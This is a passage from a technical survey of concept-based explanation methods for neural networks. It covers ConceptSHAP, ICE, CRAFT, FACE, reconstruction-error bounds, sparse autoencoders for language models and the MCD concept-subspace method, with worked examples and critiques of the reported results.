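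The formula needs a completeness score for every subset. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but 53 have about nine quadrillion. For large sets, Yeh and colleagues use KernelSHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee that scores a selection of subsets and fits a linear regression. The regression assumes that each concept adds a fixed amount whenever it is present, and the fitted amounts are the estimated shares. Each subset gets the weight

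(m − 1) / [ (number of subsets of that size) · |S| · (m − |S|) ]

With four concepts, a single concept or a set of three has a weight of 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, and a pair has a weight of 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125. With these weights, the regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes all subsets and is forced to match the scores of the empty and the full set. If it uses only a sample of subsets, it estimates them, and the paper reports no margin of error for these estimates.

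### A test with known shapes

The first experiment used artificial images for which the correct concepts were known. Each of 15 kinds of shape appeared in an image with probability one half, in a random colour and place. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for example, was "shapes 2 and 3, or shapes 4 and 5". A good method should return only those five shapes.

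Yeh and colleagues had each method find five concepts. For each concept, participants saw the ten nearest image patches and picked the shape that the patches had in common. Each of the 20 participants judged two methods, and each method had eight judges. An automatic alignment score measured how accurately the concepts predicted whether each relevant shape was present. Guessing would score about 0.5.

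| Method | Correct shapes (of 5) | Answers that matched the most common one (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal components | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| K-means on patches | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | – |

The judges mostly agreed on what ACE's concepts showed, so the concepts were clear enough, but ACE had found the same shape more than once. One principal component mixed two shapes, and one k-means concept showed an irrelevant shape. The completeness term discourages repeated and irrelevant concepts because neither helps the head predict the labels.

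The main version of ACE in this test grouped square patches instead of superpixels, which is a substantial change to the method. This change doesn't explain the result, because the version with superpixels did slightly worse. Both versions were still used very differently from normal, since ACE is usually run on one class of photographs at a time.

The preprint suggests that the new method performed better partly because it captures non-linear relationships. Some of the labels were exclusive-or functions, which TCAV can miss. But every relevant shape also appeared in a label that was a plain "or" of several shapes, so a first-order score could in principle have found all five.

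The judges were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning. This matters little for recognising a cross or a circle, but their results are weak evidence of how well a doctor would recognise less distinct concepts. More seriously, all judges of a method saw the same five concepts, so the reported spread measures disagreement among people, not how often another training run would also find all five shapes. The methods were also set to find five concepts, the correct number, which nobody knows for a real network.

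### Fifty kinds of animal

The second data set, Animals with Attributes, contains photographs of 50 animal classes. Yeh and colleagues trained 70 concepts and removed one of any two whose dot product exceeded 0.95, which left 53. Each patch covered 127 × 127 pixels. At an earlier layer, where patches covered 95 × 95 pixels, the concepts were smaller, such as eyes instead of heads.

Because the method learns one set of concepts for all classes, it can show what classes have in common. Concept 7, grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Concept 8 was an oval head with large dark eyes, which rabbits, squirrels and weasels shared. Other concepts showed sky or sea, sandy ground and a grey surface like asphalt, so the network apparently used the background as well as the animal.

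The names of these concepts are less certain. The main text describes concept 46 as a fairly rectangular head, important for bobcats, lions and tigers but also for antelopes and gorillas. The appendix calls the same concept the front face of cat-like animals, which doesn't fit an antelope or a gorilla. Yeh and colleagues also showed only concepts whose nearest patches in the class had an average dot product above 0.8. The gallery covers all 50 classes for the new method but only three for principal components and k-means, so readers can't compare the methods visually for most classes.

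A small study with ten people compared the methods directly. Participants saw four patches of a concept and chose which of three further patches belonged with them. The two wrong options came from the same class of animal. Participants chose correctly 73.3% of the time for the new method, 60% for k-means and 26.7% for principal components. Guessing would give 33.3%.

Each method had only three concepts in this study, so these percentages correspond to 22, 18 and 8 correct answers out of 30. The advantage over principal components is clear, but the advantage over k-means is only four answers and could easily be chance. The closeness term works much like clustering, so the two methods could plausibly produce equally recognisable concepts.

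On both the shapes and the animals, the new method had the highest completeness at the numbers of concepts tested, but the comparison favours it because it was the only method trained to maximise completeness. Yeh and colleagues also trained a version without the likelihood term, so that only closeness and overlap guided the concepts, and its completeness was much lower. This confirms that recognisable groups of patches don't automatically contain the information the head needs. Nobody tested this version on people, so it is unclear whether raising completeness makes concepts less recognisable.

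A reviewer asked why the experiments didn't use ImageNet, as earlier work on concept vectors had, and thought the authors' response only partly answered the question.

### Four concepts for film reviews

The third experiment used text instead of images. The network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and a "patch" was a run of ten consecutive words. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The network's accuracy was 0.9 and chance was 0.5, so the head was still right about 89% of the time. A high completeness score is easier to reach on this task, however, because with two classes a single number that tracks how positive a review is could be nearly enough.

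For each concept, Yeh and colleagues then took the 500 nearest phrases, added five of them at random to the end of every test review, and recorded the network's average output, where higher means more positive. The average for unaltered reviews was 0.516.

| Concept | Frequent words in its nearest phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average output with its phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
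| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

A reviewer had asked for a control, in case any added text would shift the output. Adding five random sentences left the average almost unchanged at 0.498, so the shifts depend on what the phrases contain. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the network responds to the discovered concepts, because it doesn't rely on the recovery map. It is still a modest test, since any list of harsh phrases would probably lower a sentiment classifier's output, and the experiment didn't compare the discovered phrases with phrases from k-means or a simple list of negative words.

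The sizes of the shifts don't match the ConceptSHAP values. Concept 1 moved the output almost three times as far as concept 2, and concept 4 moved it twice as far as concept 3, but in each pair the concept with the larger shift has the smaller share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 can't account for. This is possible, since a share measures how many extra reviews a concept helps to classify, and a strong phrase may only shift the output on reviews that were already clear. They didn't test this, for instance by checking which reviews the head gets wrong without concept 2.

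The shares add up to 0.901, but the efficiency property requires them to add up to the completeness of the set, 0.97. Rounding can explain at most 0.007 of the 0.069 difference. Sampling is also an unlikely cause, because four concepts have only 16 subsets, which could all be scored. The preprint and the published paper contain the same figures and don't mention the discrepancy. Google Research (2024) released a script for the animal photographs, but it learns 8 concepts instead of 70 and has no code for the reviews.

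Shapley values add up to less than the full score when the empty set has a positive value. *Explaining a ML Model using Shapley Values* gives an example in which three players together produce 100 and the output without any players is 5, so the players' shares add up to 95. An empty-set completeness of 0.069 would explain the gap in the IMDB figures, but the ConceptSHAP paper doesn't report one, and by design the score should be 0 when there are no concepts. The cause of the gap is unknown, and because it is larger than the 0.026 difference between concepts 1 and 2, their order is weak evidence that one matters more than the other.

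### Later tests and uses

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments on shapes or animals. The closest thing to a replication is *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to text as a baseline for a new one and called it ConceptSHAP. Zhao and colleagues learned ten concepts from the second-to-last layer of a small transformer trained from scratch and of the pretrained models BERT and T5. They used IMDB reviews and AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics.

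The paper that introduced HI-Concept measured how often the prediction from the concept scores agreed with the model's own prediction. It then set one concept's score to zero, passed the rest through the recovery map, and recorded how much the agreement changed on average. HI-Concept itself adds a training term that rewards concepts whose removal changes the prediction.

| Data and model | Agreement, ConceptSHAP | Change per removed concept, ConceptSHAP | Change per removed concept, HI-Concept |
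|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 84.4% | 1.3 points | 11.1 points |
| IMDB, T5 | 60.2% | 20.2 points | 38.3 points |
| AG-News, small transformer | 73.0% | 0.0 points | 7.1 points |
| AG-News, BERT | 93.5% | 4.4 points | 10.5 points |
| AG-News, T5 | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 52.2 points |

The 84.4% agreement on IMDB is well below what the completeness of 0.97 would suggest, even though the set had ten concepts instead of four. The network and the measure were different, so this doesn't contradict the original result, but it suggests that the method doesn't always score so high. On AG-News with T5, the method failed completely. Ten principal components reached 97.4% agreement there, so ten numbers could hold the necessary information, but training failed to find suitable ones. T5 chooses among 32,128 possible output words, which makes the recovery map harder to train.

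Zhao and colleagues conclude from the small changes that the discovered concepts are often merely correlated with the predictions. Redundancy could also explain the small changes, because if several of the ten concepts carry the same information about four news topics, removing any one changes little, even though removing all of them would do serious damage. ConceptSHAP was designed to handle this redundancy, which the leave-one-out test misses. The test also intervenes on the input to the recovery map, so it can't show what the original model would do if the concept were missing from the text. HI-Concept leads partly because it was trained to do well on this kind of test.

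The worry about correlation is still justified, because the likelihood term rewards any direction that helps predict the label. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues note that concepts cleaned of spurious correlations may never be fully complete, because those correlations can give the input extra predictive information. Maximising completeness therefore favours concepts that include this information.

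*Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, a 2021 paper on another Shapley-based score, argues that completeness measures only part of what a good explanation needs, and that a concept's score should also correlate with how much the output changes when the concept is removed. The IMDB experiment added phrases instead of removing them, but such a criterion would detect the kind of mismatch it found between shares and shifts.

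*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) adapted parts of the approach to study groups of simulated agents, such as three agents that each earn rewards by climbing one of three hills. The method first learns a compact description of how the agents behave, then uses a modified version of the concept framework to measure how complete the resulting groups of behaviours are. This shows that the framework can be applied beyond images and text, but the study isn't an independent check of the framework because Been Kim was an author of both papers.

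In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues build the concept set for a text classifier gradually instead of learning all concepts at once. They repeatedly add a concept that is both important and identifiable, aiming for a complete set. This avoids choosing the number of concepts in advance, but concepts that help only in combination, as in the exclusive-or example, may be hard to find one at a time.

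## Factorising activations, and what reconstruction guarantees

Yeh and colleagues train concepts to predict the correct labels, whereas factorisation methods look for a small set of directions whose weighted sums approximate every activation. If the rebuilt activations are close enough to the originals, the head must produce nearly the same class scores from them. Kůr and colleagues worked out how close they need to be.

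### One table, different constraints

Put the activations of many patches in a table T, with one row per patch. A factorisation approximates the table as a product:

T ≈ SC

Each row of C is a concept direction, and each row of S lists how much of each concept a patch contains. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and finding one is called dictionary learning. For 50 photographs and VGG-16, T has 2,450 × 512, or about 1.25 million, numbers. With 25 concepts, S and C together have about 74,000 numbers.

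Suppose three patches show a tyre, a logo, and both at once. Their activations are (4, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2) and (4, 2, 4). The third is the sum of the first two, so those two can serve as the concept directions:

| Patch | Activation | Tyre score | Logo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre | (4, 0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Logo | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (4, 2, 4) | 1 | 1 |

These scores are not dot products. The tyre patch has a dot product of 4 with the logo direction, because both have a positive third number, but its logo score is 0 because the tyre direction already accounts for the whole activation.

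For a new patch, we keep the directions fixed and find the scores that bring the rebuilt activation closest to the original. For (3, 0, 6), the best scores are 1 and 1, which rebuild it as (4, 2, 4). The difference, (−1, −2, 2), is at right angles to both directions, so no other scores give a closer match. Its length, 3, is the reconstruction error.

Fel and colleagues showed that k-means, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders all solve this problem and differ only in their constraints. They compared three of them on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet-50:

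| Method | Constraint | Relative reconstruction error | Share of scores that are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each patch has exactly one concept, with score 1 | 0.66 | 95% |
| PCA | Directions are at right angles | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF | No negative numbers in S or C | 0.57 | 44% |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes S, and few scores are above zero | – | – |

In the tyre example, k-means with two clusters groups the mixed patch with the tyre patch and reconstructs both as (4, 1, 3), a tyre with half a logo. PCA can reconstruct all three patches exactly, but it can't return the tyre and logo directions because they aren't at right angles. PCA without mean subtraction returns (0.72, 0.28, 0.64), a mixture of the two, and (−0.61, 0.69, 0.39), which is roughly "logo instead of tyre". Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so no patch could have activations along the second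 direction alone.

NMF finds the tyre and logo directions here, because any other pair that fits exactly would need a negative number. In general, though, several non-negative factorisations may fit equally well. Because NMF can only add concepts, it tends to split activations into parts. Fel and colleagues prefer it as a compromise because it reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA, with far fewer active concepts per patch. But even PCA's error vector is more than half as long as the activation, so all three methods leave out a great deal.

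### ICE

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE as a replacement for ACE's clustering. Unlike ACE, ICE can rebuild the activation from its concepts and run the head on the result, so an analyst can measure what the concepts leave out.

ICE passes unaltered photographs of one class through the network and factorises the activations at all grid positions of the last convolutional layer. A concept's weight is the dot product of its direction with the class's weight vector. The concept's contribution to a photograph's class score is this weight times the concept's average score over the grid. ICE illustrates each concept with the photographs that have the highest average scores for it, and highlights the positions where the concept is strong.

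Zhang and colleagues factorised activations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the 200 classes of a bird data set, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from activations rebuilt by NMF or PCA lowered accuracy by only 2–5%. This test was fairly lenient, because each factorisation used photographs of a single class and only five classes counted as possible answers.

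They also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose the matching concept from five of the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and photographs | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

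NMF was clearly better than PCA for all three networks, but its advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The 157 participants were spread over nine groups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The k-means version clustered grid positions rather than the segments ACE uses, so the study didn't test ACE itself.

Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were as confident as those who saw NMF concepts (about 78% in both groups), but they were right half as often. PCA preserves predictions best, but its concepts are the hardest to understand, so a high fidelity score can't replace a test with people.

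### CRAFT

CRAFT also uses NMF, but it works on crops of photographs and averages each crop's activations over the grid before factorising them. ICE uses one dictionary for every position, so its procedure doesn't support Fel and colleagues' argument that it would treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as separate concepts.

CRAFT's more important additions come after the first factorisation. Late layers merge different features of a class, so a concept found there may be a confusing mixture. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest for such a concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts.

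To test this, Fel and colleagues asked 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five crops. Experts were right 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. The other participants were right 61% of the time for concepts and 67% for sub-concepts, a difference that was just statistically significant. When participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, about three quarters thought it fitted the sub-concept better.

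CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with a Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. To compute it, CRAFT multiplies each concept's score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records how much the output varies. A concept's index is the share of that variation that would remain if all the other concepts were fixed. Suppose the head computes a class score with weights (2, 1, 2). For the patch that shows both objects, the tyre contributes 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12 and the logo contributes 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. Variance grows with the square of a contribution, so the indices are 144/180 = 0.8 and 36/180 = 0.2. A contribution of −12 would also have an index of 0.8, so the index can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

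On more than 100,000 images, ranking the same concepts by Sobol index made the class score fall faster during deletion and rise faster during insertion than ranking them by TCAV score. Unlike TCAV, the Sobol index measures the effect of large changes such as deletion.

CRAFT also shows where in a photograph a concept appears. Ordinary saliency methods require the gradient of a concept's score with respect to the pixels, but NMF finds the score by repeated optimisation rather than by a formula. CRAFT calculates this gradient from the conditions that hold at the optimum, without retracing every step of the optimisation.

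Fel and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants studied photographs with the network's decisions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new photographs. The scores below are the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations.

| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves (a biased network) | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
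| Fossil leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, average accuracy rose from about 62% to 94%. This is much more direct evidence that concepts can help people than Kim and colleagues' experiment, which tested only saliency maps. But the benefit depends heavily on the task. For leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best saliency map, and for foxes, people did worse with concepts than with no explanation.

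### FACE and the limits of reconstruction error

NMF tries to rebuild every part of an activation equally well, although the head may ignore some parts and depend heavily on others. Bhusal and colleagues therefore add a second term to the quantity that NMF minimises:

½ |T − SC|² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the model's class probabilities for the original activations, and q contains those for the rebuilt ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q agree and grows as they move further apart. The weight λ sets how much this agreement counts. This objective uses the model's own predictions instead of the true labels used by Yeh and colleagues.

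The experiments used 25 concepts and photographs that the model had classified correctly. For the class "train" in COCO, a data set of everyday scenes, the head was right for only 40% of the activations that CRAFT rebuilt and for all of those that FACE rebuilt. On ImageNet the average results were as follows (lower is better):

| Network | Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Reconstruction error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
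| ResNet-34 | Divergence of predictions | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| MobileNetV2 | Reconstruction error | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
| MobileNetV2 | Divergence of predictions | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |

For both networks, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error and the highest divergence, so rebuilding activations more closely doesn't always preserve predictions better. FACE had the lowest divergence, but its lead over CRAFT was small for ResNet-34. Bhusal and colleagues prove that the total difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most √(2 × divergence). For a divergence of 0.22, this bound is about 0.66 out of a possible 2, which is a weak guarantee for an average photograph.

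Some of FACE's advantage over CRAFT may have nothing to do with the added term. For MobileNetV2, FACE also had the lower reconstruction error, as it did in four of the six comparisons across all data sets. CRAFT's plain NMF minimises only that error, so with the same activations and the same number of concepts, its best solution can't have a higher error than FACE's. Either CRAFT's optimisation stopped early at a poor solution, or the two methods factorised different activations.

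Varying λ within FACE is a cleaner test of whether the term helps. On ImageNet and COCO, a small value such as 10⁻⁵ improved the deletion and insertion results, while values of 1,000 or more made them much worse. FACE can also give a different explanation from CRAFT. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, and FACE's was the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people find FACE's concepts as easy to recognise as CRAFT's. The method works only with convolutional networks.

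### From reconstruction error to output error

Bhusal and colleagues argue that a small reconstruction error offers no control over the predictions, because the head can amplify it by any amount. Kůr and colleagues show that it does offer control once we know how much the head can amplify. They compare three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations.
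- The rebuilt-model error is the distance between the original outputs and those the head produces from the rebuilt activations.
- The best-recovery error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

Let L be the head's sensitivity, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two activations. For a single class score from a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector. Then

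best-recovery error ≤ rebuilt-model error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activation and applying the head is one way to get from concept scores to outputs, and the best way is at least as good. The second holds because, by the definition of L, the head's outputs for the original and rebuilt activations are at most L times as far apart as the activations themselves. This is true for every input, so it is also true for the root mean square.

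The tyre example gives concrete numbers. Suppose the patches (3, 0, 6) and (4, 2, 4) are equally common. Both have a tyre score of 1 and a logo score of 1, so both are rebuilt as (4, 2, 4). Their reconstruction errors are 3 and 0, and the root mean square is √(9/2) = 2.12. Now take two linear heads whose weight vectors both have length 3:

| Head weights | Original outputs | Rebuilt outputs | Best-recovery error | Rebuilt-model error | L × reconstruction error |
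|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −2) | −9 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 4.5 | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 18 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 0 | 0 | 6.36 |

For the first head, the lost part of the activation points along the weight vector, so the output error is as large as the bound allows. The best recovery gives −4.5 for both patches, halfway between the true outputs, which makes its error somewhat smaller. The lost part has no effect on the second head's output. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees a small output error if L is moderate, but a large reconstruction error doesn't show that the concepts are incomplete.

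The guarantee also doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. As with the completeness score, enough random directions reduce all three errors to zero.

### Contributions that add up to the wrong model

Rebuilding activations also makes it easy to divide a class score among the concepts. If the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of directions and the head is linear, the rebuilt class score is

baseline + Σ (concept score × the head's response to that direction)

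Each term in the sum is one concept's contribution, so the contributions and the baseline add up exactly. Kůr and colleagues show that three common ways of calculating a contribution then give the same result: adding the concept to an empty activation, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its score by the slope of the output. ICE's contributions are of this kind.

But the contributions add up to the rebuilt model's score. With head weights (1, 2, −2), the tyre and logo directions each contribute 4 − 4 = 0. For the patch (3, 0, 6), the contributions sum to the rebuilt score of 0, but the network's original score is −9. The explanation is additive but accounts for none of what produced the −9. In general, the gap between the summed contributions and the original score is the rebuilt-model error, so an ICE or CRAFT explanation should report that error too.

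If the head or the decoder (the function that rebuilds the activation) is non-linear, the contributions may not even add up to the rebuilt model's output. Suppose the output is the product of two concept scores, both equal to 1. Adding either concept to an empty activation changes nothing, so the contributions are 0 and 0. Removing either one from the full activation lowers the output by 1, so the contributions are 1 and 1. Neither pair sums to the output, which is 1. The same problem arises if we explain probabilities instead of class scores, because the softmax isn't linear.

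Fel and colleagues proved that at the last layer, where contributions are exact, removing concepts in order of their contributions gives the best possible deletion curve, and adding them in that order gives the best possible insertion curve. Each photograph has its own contributions, so they could also examine mistakes. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of photographs. When the top concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

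### The bounds on an ImageNet network

Kůr and colleagues measured how close the errors come to their bounds in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They drew 25,000 validation photographs, found concepts on half, measured errors on the other half, and repeated this with three random seeds. They did this both just before the final layer, where each photograph is represented by 2,048 numbers, and after the last residual stage, where it is represented by 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions. The table shows the rebuilt-model error as a fraction of its bound for 5, 25 and 50 concepts.

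| Method | Before the final layer | After the last residual stage |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.270, 0.265, 0.261 | 0.106, 0.103, 0.099 |
| NMF | 0.270, 0.264, 0.261 | 0.106, 0.102, 0.101 |
| K-means | 0.267, 0.264, 0.262 | 0.105, 0.103, 0.102 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.269, 0.265, 0.264 | 0.106, 0.102, 0.099 |
| Autoencoder with a non-linear decoder | 0.268, 0.257, 0.250 | 0.104, 0.096, 0.092 |

The actual error was about a quarter of the bound at the first place and a tenth at the second. The factor of about 0.26 arises because L describes the direction to which the head is most sensitive, while the reconstruction errors were spread over many directions. After the last residual stage, the head also averages over the 49 positions, so errors partly cancel, which multiplies the error by a further factor of about 0.38.

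The fractions hardly vary between methods, so in this network a method that halves the reconstruction error should also roughly halve the error in the class scores. ICE's results in the FACE experiments seem to contradict this, but those experiments measured probabilities after the softmax, in other networks and with separate concepts for each class. The fractions also don't measure how good the concepts were, because a fraction of 0.26 can occur with a large error or a small one. The error in the predicted class's score was about 6 points on average.

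Nobody can compute the best-recovery error exactly, so Kůr and colleagues trained new functions to predict the outputs from the concept scores. The largest reduction in the rebuilt-model error was about 9%, for PCA with 25 concepts before the final layer. The new functions did not improve k-means there, because a linear head already turns each k-means centre into the cluster's average output, which is the best guess given only the cluster. A better-trained function might still recover more in the other cases, but the results suggest a trained recovery map adds little at these layers.

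With the four linear decoders, the contributions added up to the rebuilt score with an error below 0.00002. With the non-linear decoder and 50 concepts, the error reached 3.5 points when the contributions came from adding concepts and 4.5 when they came from removing them, but stayed below 0.1 with the slope method. Kůr and colleagues also derived a bound on the error for the non-linear decoder, but it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it has little practical use.

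### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to find concepts in language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text. An autoencoder of this kind computes its concept scores in a single step and then rebuilds the activation:

s = ReLU(Wφ(x) + b), rebuilt activation = Cᵀs + b′

Training adjusts W, C and the constants b and b′ to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. The penalty keeps most scores at zero. The dictionary is usually much larger than in ICE or CRAFT, often with tens of thousands of directions, but only a few dozen may be active at once.

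Researchers usually score the result by substitution. They replace the model's activation with the rebuilt one, let the rest of the model run, and measure its loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. The "loss recovered" compares this with the loss when the activation is all zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activation) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

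A value of 1 means the substitution did no harm, and 0 means it was no better than substituting zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the value can even be negative. The formula resembles accuracy-based completeness, but it has no trained recovery map, so it measures how the model performs with the rebuilt activation, not the best performance that could be recovered from it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the model's own fixed weights may not be able to use a rebuilt activation even if a newly fitted classifier can read it. Some autoencoders are trained directly for substitution. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), they replace the reconstruction error with the divergence between the model's original and new predictions, which is the term that FACE adds to NMF.

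The loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because it uses all-zero activations as the baseline, and these perform very poorly. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 10, and the loss with the rebuilt activation is 3.35. The loss recovered is (10 − 3.35)/(10 − 3.0) = 0.95, but the typical probability of the correct next word has fallen by about 30%. A high value also doesn't require carefully learned concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values matched fully trained ones of a standard type on this kind of test, and sometimes beat them.

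In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types to test whether better reconstruction brings other benefits. They scored them on eight measures, such as whether a single direction can detect a given concept and whether changing one fact about a city leaves other facts intact. Gains on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, didn't reliably bring gains on the others. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn directions at several levels of detail at once, were slightly worse than some other types at rebuilding activations with a given number of active directions, but they were the best on five of the eight measures. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 directions, reconstruction improved for every type, but most types got worse at keeping different concepts apart.

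This conclusion depends on the other measures being sound, but Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two are not. One tests whether removing a few directions can rid a classifier of a bias, and the other tests whether removing the directions for one category leaves other categories unharmed. With 500 directions removed, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. On artificial data with known concepts, the first measure ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Most of the other measures Chanin tested were too noisy to distinguish similar autoencoders, and none distinguished them as clearly as reconstruction error.

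Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five measures, including the two faulty ones. Their lead on the other three still supports the claim that reconstruction isn't enough, but less strongly than a lead on all five would.

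## Concepts as subspaces of several dimensions

Most methods described so far give each concept a single direction, so patches can differ only in how much of the concept they contain. A concept subspace has several directions, which suits concepts that vary in more than one way, such as a wheel seen from different angles.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two directions to represent. If the days are evenly spaced and Monday is at (1, 0), the first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday (both 0.62) or Wednesday from Saturday (both −0.22). Another direction could give every day a different value, but it would still place some days next to each other that are far apart on the circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to compute sums like "two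 days after Saturday".

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether the circle works as a continuous scale of time. Moving an activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while moving it off the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The circle may consist of seven separate positions. Describing them would still take two numbers, but a circular shape in the activations doesn't establish how the model uses it.

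### From single channels to free subspaces

Vielhaben and colleagues order the methods by how restrictive they are. Network Dissection, an early method, is the most restrictive because it matches concepts to single channels. PCA requires perpendicular directions, while TCAV, ACE and the method of Yeh and colleagues allow directions at any angle. MCD allows subspaces, each with its own number of dimensions.

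MCD can therefore represent any concept that the other methods can, but its explanations aren't necessarily better. A subspace with more dimensions tends to capture more of any activation, and one that fills the whole space captures all of it, so a fair comparison has to account for the number of dimensions as well as the number of concepts.

A linear head is also a weaker justification for linear concepts than it looks. Each class score depends only on the activation's component along one direction, the class weight vector w. The extra dimensions of a "wheel" subspace can describe how wheels differ, but each concept still adds only one number to the class score.

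### How MCD finds its subspaces

*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) was the first paper to find concepts with sparse subspace clustering, which groups points by writing each one as a combination of a few others. MCD uses the same idea. Suppose five patches have the activations (2, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0), (3, 4, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 5). The third is the sum of the first two, and the fifth is 2.5 times the fourth. The first three therefore lie in one plane and the last two on one line.

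Distance alone could mislead us here. The patch (2, 1, 0) is closer to (0, 0, 2), which is on the line, than to (3, 4, 0), which is in its own plane. The distances are 3.0 and 3.2. K-means relies on such distances and doesn't look for planes or lines.

With real activations, the combinations are never exact, so MCD uses a version of the algorithm that tolerates noise and balances matching each activation closely against using few others. Changing this balance tenfold made little difference to the results. An activation that needs large coefficients probably doesn't fit any shared subspace. MCD treats it as an outlier if the sum of its coefficients' absolute values is above the 75th percentile, which would remove about a quarter of the activations. The algorithm then links activations that appear in each other's combinations and divides them into groups with strong links within them and weak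 links between them.

MCD runs PCA on each group and keeps the leading directions as the basis of the concept. It sets the number of directions with a rule of thumb that estimates how many dimensions the data occupy, so concepts can differ in dimension. The user can fix the number of concepts, let the algorithm choose it from the pattern of links, or keep adding concepts until they reach a chosen completeness.

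The leftover subspace contains every vector at right angles to all the concepts. Including it lets MCD divide every activation into one part per concept and a leftover part. This division is unique only if no concept contains a nonzero vector that is a sum of vectors from the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two concepts overlap except at the origin, which isn't quite enough. For example, the lines from the origin through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at the origin, but (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The problem is unlikely to arise when a few concepts occupy a small part of a large space.

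### Dividing a class score

Suppose a class has the weights w = (3, 0, 4), and a concept spans the first two axes. The leftover subspace is then the third axis. A patch with activation (2, 1, 1) divides into (2, 1, 0) for the concept and (0, 0, 1) for the leftover. Apart from the head's constant term, its class score is

3 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 10

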